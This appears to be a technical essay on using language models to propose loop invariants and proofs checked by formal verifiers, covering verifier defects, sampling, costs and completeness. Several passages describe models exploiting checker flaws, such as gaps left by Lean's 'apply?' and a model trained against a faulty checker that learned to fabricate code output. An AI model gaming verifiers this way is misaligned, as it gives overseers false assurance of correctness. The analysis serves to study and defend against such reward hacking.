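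The attempts are not independent either, because a proposer's candidates for one claim tend to resemble each other. Suppose that a proposer can reach a defect for only one false claim in a thousand, and that one in a thousand of its candidates for that claim does so. The average e is still one in a million, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is still about 0.0001. For a million attempts, the chance is only 0.1%, whereas independent attempts would give 63%, because the proposer can never reach a defect for the other 999 claims in a thousand.

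Correct answers show the same pattern. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a 27% success rate on 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries each. The rates measured for each problem give 61% instead, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

However, a small rewording can count as a new attempt. Sun and colleagues describe a bug in cvc5 that appeared only when the formula contained a quantifier almost irrelevant to its meaning. A proposer that expresses one idea in many ways may therefore take the solver down many different paths. The 63% estimate assumes that attempts are independent. If each of N attempts has a chance of at most e of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most N × e, whether or not the attempts are independent.

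### Sampling, selection and training

Some verifier errors are random, such as a memory fault that corrupts one answer. A proposer cannot aim for these, so the risk from them depends only on the number of attempts. Other errors depend on the candidate, and selection can make these more common among the accepted candidates. A tool that samples until something passes discards the rejected candidates and keeps any that pass because of a defect in the verifier, even if the proposer never looked for one.

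Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, counted such cases. They had three language models write Lean proofs for 659 competition problems and at first accepted any proof that compiled and did not contain Lean's placeholder "sorry". However, a defect in older versions of Lean meant that the search command "apply?" could leave a gap without the usual warning (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*). Vamshi and Yang then found the gaps by listing the axioms behind every accepted proof. The table shows the results for one of the models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

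| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems accepted as solved | False | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With plain sampling, quadrupling the attempts added four false solutions and only one genuine one. Guided search, which uses the compiler's verdicts to decide which line of proof to pursue, found more false and more genuine solutions than plain sampling. At 128 attempts, the false share was about the same for both methods. The counts come from single runs, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute them to the search method. The other two models produced no false solutions despite the same defect, so the rate of false solutions depended on the proposer.

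Selection can do more damage when the verifier gives a score and the tool keeps the highest-scoring candidate. M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, generated random short programs and chose among them either by running them on test inputs or by using a crude learned judge that looked only at surface features. With 2,048 programs to choose from, those chosen by running them were right on 83% of the inputs on average. The judge's choices were right on only 10%, worse than when it chose from 512, even though no program was designed to deceive it. A program verifier is far more accurate than this judge, so the experiment shows how selection can pick out a verifier's errors, but not how often that would happen in verification.

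Training on the verdict also changes what the proposer sends. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a deliberately faulty checker. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write code and make up the code's output. It ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The outcome could be this bad even if the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start.

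In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. They note that in the arithmetic experiments, a trigger that worked only half the time was not exploited. A deterministic defect is therefore especially dangerous in training, because it rewards the same behaviour every time.

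Training does not always teach a model to exploit a verifier's errors. Zhang trained small models for 400 steps on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The share of wrong programs among those accepted did not grow, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Training seems to have selected existing errors rather than taught the models to exploit the tests, though the result might differ with larger models or longer training. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that DeepSeek's 7B prover may have learned to exploit the Lean defect by using "apply?" while a much larger version did not, which would explain why the smaller one did better on some problems.

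Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, train models on results from program verifiers and add an audit that overrides the verifier. If a program passes by changing its specification or assuming what it should prove, it scores below a legitimate partial proof. This removes the reward for known tricks, but an invariant that triggered an unknown solver bug would pass the audit and get the top score.

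If a tool keeps accepted errors as examples, they can influence later proposals even without training, as happened with AlphaVerus. *NOVA* (2026) models this feedback and finds that a system can keep regenerating and reinforcing such errors.

### When a hostile proposer matters again

For a given false claim, let D be the set of candidates that the verifier wrongly accepts, and let e be the probability that a proposer's next candidate is in D. If the verifier is sound, D is empty for every false claim, so e is 0 for every proposer, including a hostile one. If D has at least one member, e can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the proposer. A hostile proposer that knows a member of D can get the false claim accepted on its first attempt.

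The original argument therefore still holds for each false claim whose D is empty. For the others, a low e measured with one model gives no assurance about a different model, or about the same model after further training, because e depends on the proposer as well as the verifier. Soundness depends only on the verifier, so calling a verifier "nearly sound" because its error rate is low suggests a much stronger guarantee than it gives.

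### Two checkers

A common remedy is to accept a candidate only if two checkers both accept it. If each wrongly accepts one candidate in a million and their errors are independent, both will wrongly accept one in a trillion. A million attempts to get a false claim accepted would then have a one-in-a-million chance of success. But if the second checker also accepts a tenth of the candidates that the first wrongly accepts, the joint rate is one in ten million, and a million attempts have about a 10% chance of success. The second checker's error rate should therefore be measured on the candidates that the first wrongly accepts, since its rate on ordinary candidates may be far lower.

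Separate programs can easily share an error. Philipp found that versions of two solvers, Boolector and Bitwuzla, misinterpreted the same construct for defining several names at once, so both wrongly returned "unsat". In his own system, different kernels and solvers check the proofs of the two checkers, which limits shared errors there. The specifications, parsers and reviews have less protection, because almost all the agents that wrote them use the same AI model. Philipp suggests using a different family of models for one member of each pair.

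Two checkers can also agree because they received the same wrong input. If a translator represents a 32-bit variable as an unbounded integer, two correct solvers can both return "unsat" for the wrong formula. To catch that error, the second checker has to start from the original program.

Shared errors are much worse among AI judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. A majority vote among judges can even increase the share of wrong answers among those accepted. According to Iyengar, this happens when voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. If every checker has to accept, adding a checker can only remove acceptances, but the share of wrong answers among the remaining ones can still rise if the added checker rejects a larger fraction of the correct answers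 than of the wrong ones.

### Certificates, restrictions and caps

Proof certificates make D smaller, because a wrong "unsat" is then accepted only if the proof checker also errs. They do not remove errors in the specification or the translation.

Restricting the input language removes members of D for every proposer, including hostile ones. *LeanTree* bans "apply?" by default, and Philipp's parsers reject any SMT-LIB feature that Verus does not use. These restrictions also make some correct candidates impossible to write, and defects in the permitted part of the language remain.

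A cap on attempts limits accidental errors through the bound N × e, and it also prevents late acceptances, which are the least trustworthy. Suppose again that 90% of programs are safe, and that for half of those each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a valid proof, while the other half never get one. With an e of one in a million, a program accepted on the first attempt has about one chance in 450,000 of being unsafe. By the ninetieth attempt, nearly all the provable programs have already passed, so a program accepted then has about one chance in 39 of being unsafe. With a sound verifier, an acceptance on the ninetieth attempt would be as trustworthy as one on the first.

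Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when a wrong program carried a penalty. Their verifier was a set of ordinary tests, which let through far more errors than a program verifier should, so their number does not apply to program verifiers. A cap on attempts must also account for the number of claims. At 100 attempts each, 10,000 false claims would produce about one false pass in total. A cap also does not protect against a hostile proposer that already knows a defect in the verifier.

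Rechecking accepted results with a different tool offers some protection, provided the tool does not share the verifier's defect. It adds little work because most candidates never reach it. Listing the axioms was enough to remove the false proofs that Vamshi and Yang found, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the same step along with a stricter checker called comparator. But if the second tool's results are used to train the proposer, the proposer can learn to satisfy both tools. At least one check should therefore stay outside the training and search, with its verdicts hidden from the proposer.

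## What poor proposals cost in time and coverage

Even with a sound verifier, a bad candidate can waste time or leave a true claim unproved. The soundness theorem does not limit the time wasted or the number of true claims left unproved, and both depend heavily on the proposer.

### The price of a failed proposal

Suppose each proposal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and let E be the average number of proposals needed to get one success. The tool always makes a first proposal, which fails with probability 1 − p and leaves the tool back where it started. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. For example, a proposer that is right one time in ten needs ten proposals on average.

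Each proposal takes time from both the model and the verifier. If a model call takes m seconds, a failed check f seconds and a successful check s seconds, the average total time to the first success is (1/p − 1)(m + f) + m + s. The table uses m = 1 and s = 5, and compares proposals that fail by reaching a 30-second time limit with proposals that the solver refutes in 0.1 seconds.

| Share of proposals that succeed | Average number of proposals | Average time if failures time out | Average time if the solver refutes failures quickly |
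|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 37 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 285 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 51 minutes | 115 seconds |

The verifier rejects a wrong candidate quickly if the solver finds a counterexample early. It spends the most time on candidates that it can neither prove nor refute within its 30-second limit. A hostile proposer could send only candidates of this kind, and each would use all of that time.

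As in Iyengar's test on mathematics problems, some programs are much harder than others, so the wait is usually longer than the average p would imply. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) gave GPT-4o up to 50 attempts at each of 210 problems for which earlier research had found working invariants. The third column of the table is a forecast from the ten-attempt result, assuming all the problems are equally hard.

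| Prompt | Solved within 10 attempts | Forecast for 50 attempts | Solved within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 19% | 65% | 40% |
| With instructions | 27% | 79% | 49% |
| With two similar solved problems | 61% | 99% | 76% |

The model fell far short of the forecast with every prompt, which means many of the problems left after ten attempts must be ones it rarely or never solves. After 30 failures, the expected wait for a success is longer than it was at the start. Kamath and colleagues also saw diminishing returns after about eight answers per program. The 76% may also overstate the model's ability. For one problem, the researchers' search for similar examples returned one with the same starting values and loop, differing only in the final claim.

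### Running the ordinary verifier alongside

Some verifiers, such as UAutomizer, can search for invariants without help. A tool can therefore start the verifier on the original problem when it prompts the model for a candidate, and stop as soon as either route gives an answer. Pinto and colleagues measure their models this way. If the verifier alone takes t_b seconds, the model takes t_m, and the slower of the two queries about the candidate takes t_v, the tool answers after t_b or t_m + t_v seconds, whichever is smaller. A useless candidate then causes no delay, provided the machine has enough processors and memory to run both routes at once.

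In one study, UAutomizer alone took 214.28 seconds to verify a program that divides x by y through repeated doubling. With an invariant from a small model trained for the study, the proof took 5.39 seconds, including the model's time. In the program, a starts at 1 and b starts at y, and the inner loop doubles both, so the invariant a × y = b holds throughout. The property to prove is that r is at least 2 × y × a whenever the inner loop continues. The loop continues only if r is at least 2b, which is the same condition when a × y = b. UAutomizer's own invariant for this loop consists of 18 alternatives built around particular powers of two.

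The parallel run uses extra processor time. Here the three verifier runs take at most 5.39 seconds each, or about 16 seconds in total. If the candidate had been useless and neither of its queries had ended early, the three runs would have taken 214 seconds each, or 643 seconds in total, three times as much as the verifier alone. The user would still have had the answer after 214 seconds.

On 123 hard problems, UAutomizer alone averaged 193 seconds, and adding GPT-5.2 cut the average by 15%, to 163 seconds. The model's invariants sped up 37% of the problems, by a factor of about 11 on average, but the overall saving was small because 20 problems hit the 600-second limit with UAutomizer alone. Those 20 account for about 98 of the 193 seconds, and GPT-5.2 helped UAutomizer finish only two or three of them within the limit in each run. Pinto and colleagues timed the routes with and without GPT-5.2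 separately, so the averages leave out any slowdown from running both on one machine.

### Quokka on 866 programs

Wei and colleagues tested nine models with Quokka, which takes one candidate invariant per program from the model and uses UAutomizer for both queries. In the table, "newly solved" means UAutomizer alone could not solve the program within the same time limit.

| Model | Verified invariants | Newly solved in 60 s | Newly solved in 500 s | Average time with a 500 s limit | Model's time per program |
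|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 5 | 0 | 310 s | 0.3 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 419 | 5 | 0 | 268 s | 0.4 s |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 487 | 13 | 1 | 229 s | 1.6 s |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 500 | 11 | 0 | 222 s | 0.6 s |
| o3 | 550 | 17 | 1 | 198 s | 8.1 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 620 | 16 | 1 | 156 s | 2.7 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 17 | 1 | 119 s | 2.5 s |
| GPT-5.1 | 694 | 15 | 1 | 114 s | 1.4 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 | 105 s | 1.1 s |

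A verified invariant can add little to what a verifier proves on its own. With GPT-5.2 and a 500-second limit, Quokka solved 710 programs, and UAutomizer could solve 709 of them without help. Wei and colleagues conclude that models still struggle to supply useful invariants for the hardest problems. But they also say they focused on programs UAutomizer can solve within the time limit, which left little to gain at 500 seconds.

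The average times mostly reflect failures. They are consistent with counting every unsolved program as the full 500 seconds, in which case the 156 programs that GPT-5.2 left unsolved account for about 90 seconds of its 105-second average. Running UAutomizer alongside the proposer would avoid much of this time, since UAutomizer can solve most of the programs by itself.

Using more candidate invariants helped a little. When Wei and colleagues took eight from GPT-5.2 for each program and used whichever gave the fastest proof, Quokka newly solved 25 programs under a 60-second limit and 3 under a 500-second limit. Eight candidates require sixteen simultaneous verifier queries. Using more than eight brought no further gain because the queries competed for processors and memory. This competition is probably also why the average time under the 500-second limit rose to 144 seconds even with eight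 candidates.

Adding two solved examples to the prompt improved results with less computation. With one candidate per program, GPT-5.2 then supplied 764 verified invariants, and the average time fell to 76 seconds. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering gave worse results, with 639 verified invariants.

### Fifty timeouts

To see why so many candidates bring no benefit, Wei and colleagues manually examined the invariants in 50 randomly chosen cases where a verifier query had timed out.

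| What the model had proposed | Cases |
|---|---|
| A wrong invariant | 7 |
| The claim itself | 19 |
| Almost the claim itself | 4 |
| A trivial invariant, such as a simple bound | 9 |
| A strong invariant that was still too slow to check | 5 |
| A correct invariant for a program whose claim was false | 6 |

Only 7 of the 50 candidates were false. Far more were true but useless, including 23 that restated the claim or came close. In one program, the claim is y² − 2x + y = 0, and the model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation rearranged.

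A proof that is easy on paper can also be hard for a verifier. In another program, c and y both start at 0 and increase by 1 in each iteration, and the model proposed c = y. One line of induction proves it, but UAutomizer ran out of time. The loop also adds y⁵ to x and includes a claim about y⁶, which probably made the proof harder.

The sample covers only timeouts, so it is weak evidence of how often the models were wrong overall. Wei and colleagues also break down all failures, but their counts for GPT-5.2 add up to 546, which doesn't fit with 710 verified invariants among 866 programs.

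### From ninety proposals to one

Lemur, from 2023, shows how much the proposer matters. Wu and colleagues ran it with GPT-4 on the 133 small programs used to test Code2Inv. Lemur solved 107, compared with 92 for Code2Inv and 68 for the verifier ESBMC alone. It averaged 4.7 proposals and 33 seconds per solved program, though one program took 90 proposals. They also tested it on 47 programs that neither UAutomizer nor ESBMC could solve in ten minutes. With a fifteen-minute limit, Lemur solved 25 of these using GPT-4 and 14 using the weaker GPT-3.5, while UAutomizer and ESBMC each solved one.

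Lemur's rules would let a search go on forever in two ways. The model could keep making useless proposals for the same goal, which Wu and colleagues prevent by allowing at most k proposals per goal. It could also create an endless chain of goals. In the small loop that adds 4 to x, it could support "x is never 30" with "x is never 30 or 26", support that with "x is never 30, 26 or 22", and so on. Each statement implies the one before, so each could become the next goal while the verifier settles none of them. With 32-bit numbers the chain could reach about a billion goals, and with unbounded integers it could go on forever.

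To prevent this, Wu and colleagues require each new goal to concern an earlier line of the program than the goal it supports. If there are d earlier places for invariants, the tool makes at most k + k² + … + kᵈ proposals, which is 1,110 for k = 10 and d = 3. The limit reduces coverage somewhat, because an invariant that depends on another at the same line can't have that other invariant set as a new goal. The model has to put both into one proposal.

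Later models need far fewer attempts. *Loop Invariant Generation* (Bharti, Jha and colleagues, 2025) paired Z3 with three of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All three solved all 133 programs. The model o1 was right the first time on every program but averaged 55 seconds per program, while the smaller o1-mini needed a second attempt on five programs but averaged only 14.5 seconds.

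The comparison with Lemur is not quite fair, because Bharti and colleagues checked their invariants over unbounded integers, which ignores wrap-around, while Lemur's verifier worked on the C programs themselves. The programs had also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Wei and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.2, Quokka solved 24 of Lemur's 47 harder programs within 250 seconds and Lemur solved 18.

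### Repair and feedback

After a failure, a tool can ask for a fresh candidate or ask the model to repair the old one. Akhond and colleagues had GPT-4o repair 420 of its own incorrect invariants, two for each problem. It fixed 6% when told which condition had failed, and 16% when also shown the values from the solver's counterexample. Some of these repairs only removed a stray word that had made the formula unreadable.

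Repairs succeed only 16% of the time, but that may well be better than another fresh attempt would do, at least on problems where the model has already failed twice. With the basic prompt, ten fresh attempts solved 19% of the problems, so the average chance of success per attempt could be anywhere between about 2% and 19%.

Li and colleagues get much more from repair by looking for the mistake in the model's reasoning. Their tool, LORIS, prompts the model to justify the failed condition step by step and translate each step into a logical implication. It then checks the implications with Z3 and reports any invalid step to the model. In their example of a counter j that runs from 1 to m, the model's justification included the claim that j equals m + 1 when the loop ends. Z3 refuted this, because the loop's exit only guarantees that j is greater than m. After LORIS reported that step, the model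 added the missing bound, j ≤ m + 1.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. Of the successful runs, 41% required feedback. A successful run took 56 seconds and cost about four cents on average. Clause2Inv, which prompts the model for short clauses and combines them symbolically, succeeded in fewer runs with the same model (84.9%) but took only 12 seconds.

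The model that translates the steps also makes mistakes. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. A bad translation can mislead the model, but it cannot make a false invariant pass, because Frama-C still checks the result.

Some failures persisted through every round of feedback. In one program, either k stays at 0 or j = 2k + 2, depending on the variable flag. The model proposed "j = 2k + 2 or k = 0", which is true but not inductive because it doesn't mention flag. After feedback that preservation had failed, the model either replaced this with a weaker statement about remainders on division by 4 or deleted it. The weaker statement passed the preservation check but no longer proved the claim.

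### Training on better invariants

One way to try to raise p is to train the model on correct invariants, which UAutomizer produces in bulk. Wei and colleagues got only a small gain when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on invariants from 3,589 generated programs. Its verified invariants rose from 419 to 431, and its newly solved programs at 60 seconds rose from 5 to 7.

Pinto and colleagues blame the form of the data. UAutomizer's invariants are correct but often very long, with many type conversions and long lists of cases. When they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the raw invariants, the share of its answers with valid syntax fell from 99% to 81%. On easy programs, its share of correct invariants fell from 42% to 27%.

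The invariants are therefore simplified before training. Rewriting rules first remove trivially true conditions such as "n ≤ n". A larger language model then proposes four shorter versions of each long invariant, and UAutomizer keeps those that are correct and prove the claim. About 55% passed. Training on the simplified invariants raised Qwen3-4B's share of correct invariants on the hard problems from 23% to 44%, and the share of problems it sped up from 11% to 25%. With the ordinary verifier running alongside, a 14-billion-parameter model trained the same way matched GPT-5.2's average time of 163 seconds.

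Training can also save time without making a model correct more often. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was correct no more often after training, but the average time fell from 183 to 174 seconds. Even the best trained model solved only three or four of the 20 problems on which UAutomizer alone had timed out.

### One bad part in a good candidate

Suppose a model proposes "x is a multiple of 4 and x is below 1,000" for the claim that x is never 30. The first half alone would prove the claim, but the whole candidate is false because x reaches 1,000 after 250 iterations. A tool that treats the candidate as a single statement can report only that it failed. Houdini's filtering treats the halves separately. It deletes "x is below 1,000" because the loop takes x from 996 to 1,000, then rechecks the other half and keeps it.

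Filtering a candidate's conditions individually, rather than accepting or rejecting them all together, helps more as the candidate gets longer. If a model writes ten conditions joined by "and", and each is right with probability 0.9 independently of the others, all ten are right only about 35% of the time. If two of them are enough for the proof and don't depend on the rest, filtering succeeds whenever those two are right, which is 81% of the time.

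Filtering can also combine pieces from different answers. In a program from Kamath and colleagues, x counts up from 0 towards n, and the proof needs x to be below n at the top of the loop. One answer from GPT-4 covered only the case where a variable called input is 0, and another covered only the case where it is not 0, so the proof works only when the two are combined.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 solved 237 of 469 single-loop programs. A more detailed prompt raised this to 293, and Loopy, which adds filtering and repair, solved 398. UAutomizer alone solved 430, and at least one of the two tools solved 461, so the model's main value was on the 31 programs that Loopy solved and UAutomizer missed. On 169 programs with arrays or pointers, Loopy solved 127 and UAutomizer solved 12.

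If the solver times out while checking a condition, Houdini has to delete that condition, even if it is true. Any condition that relied on it may then fail too. For example, in Bradley's program that repeatedly replaces both x and y with their sum, the proofs of x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 rely on each other, so a timeout on either would make Houdini delete both.

Wei and colleagues argue that stronger models make it unnecessary to salvage the valid parts of failed answers. Their sample of 50 timeouts partly supports this, since only 7 of the invariants were wrong. A test by Li and colleagues also partly supports it. Adding a step to LORIS that collects the valid parts of earlier answers raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate by only half a percentage point. But the step also cut the number of tokens (the pieces of text that model providers charge for) by about a quarter, so filtering can still save money.

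### Why a true claim stays unproved

A verifier's "unknown" can have three quite different causes, and extra proposals help with only one of them.

The proposer may never have sent an adequate candidate. This accounts for most of the 50 timeouts, since 39 of the candidates were wrong, trivial or close to the claim itself. More attempts, a better prompt or a better model can help.

The tool's language may also be unable to express an adequate invariant. Suppose a tool allows only ranges of the form "x is between a and b", and the claim is again that x is never 30. Any range that always holds must contain both 0 and 32, so it also contains 30. Even a perfect proposer would fail until someone extended the language to include remainders or the word "or". Not every restriction reduces the number of programs solved, though. Quokka accepts invariants only at the tops of loops, and when Wei and colleagues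 allowed them in other places as well, it solved 697 programs instead of 710.

The last possibility is that the solver cannot check a good candidate. More time sometimes fixes this. With GPT-5.2, Quokka solved 710 programs in 500 seconds, 761 in 1,200 and 763 in 1,800, so the 500-second limit was the obstacle for about 50 programs, and waiting longer than 1,800 seconds would probably have gained little. A different kind of checker can also help, as Lean did for the certificates that LLM2Cert's solvers left unresolved.

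A user can tell these causes apart by giving the verifier an invariant that a person has already proved adequate. If the verifier accepts it, the failure came from the proposer. If the verifier cannot read it, the language is too limited, and if the answer is still "unknown", the problem is the solver.

### Completeness by enumeration

In principle, a tool can protect itself completely against the first cause. It uses a fixed language for candidates, such as all formulas built from the program's variables, whole numbers, addition, remainders on division by fixed numbers, comparisons, "and", "or" and "not". There are infinitely many of these formulas, but a program can list them in order of length so that each has a definite position. The tool then alternates between checking a candidate from the model and checking the next one on the list.

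Suppose the solver always decides the three conditions for candidates in this language, and the tool cuts off any model call that takes too long. If the language contains an adequate invariant, that invariant is at some position n on the list. The tool therefore finds a proof after checking at most n candidates from the model and n from the list, even if all the model's candidates are useless. This makes the method complete relative to the language and the solver.

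This guarantee requires at most about twice as many queries as the model or the list would need alone, whichever is fewer. If the model alone would have succeeded on its kth proposal, the alternating tool has checked at most k − 1 extra candidates from the list by then. If the list alone would have succeeded at position n, the tool has checked at most n extra candidates from the model.

The weakness is that n can be very large. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are 3.2 million strings of five symbols, such as "x mod 4 = 0". At a hundredth of a second each, checking them all would take about nine hours. The equation 5x + 3y = 300, which proves one of Pinto and colleagues' examples, has nine symbols if each digit counts as one. Checking all 512 billion strings of that length would take about 160 years. Most strings are not valid formulas, and a good program would skip them, but the number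 left to check still grows exponentially with length. In practice a tool needs the model to find long formulas, and enumeration only ensures that it can still find short ones when the model is bad.

The assumption about the solver is also restrictive. If the loop and the candidates use only addition, comparisons, and multiplication or remainders by fixed numbers, an algorithm can decide every condition over the integers. Once variables can be multiplied together, no algorithm can decide every condition, and one endless query could stop the whole search. The tool can avoid this by giving each candidate a short time limit and returning to the undecided ones later with longer limits. It will then find any adequate invariant that the solver can confirm in finite time, but it may need far more than twice as many queries.

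If the language contains no adequate invariant, the search never ends, and the tool cannot distinguish this from a search that needs more time. The search also never ends if the safety claim is false, because no candidate can prove it. To detect false claims, the tool can add a third stage to the cycle, in which it runs the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps. These runs eventually reach the violation, because every false safety claim fails after a finite number of steps.
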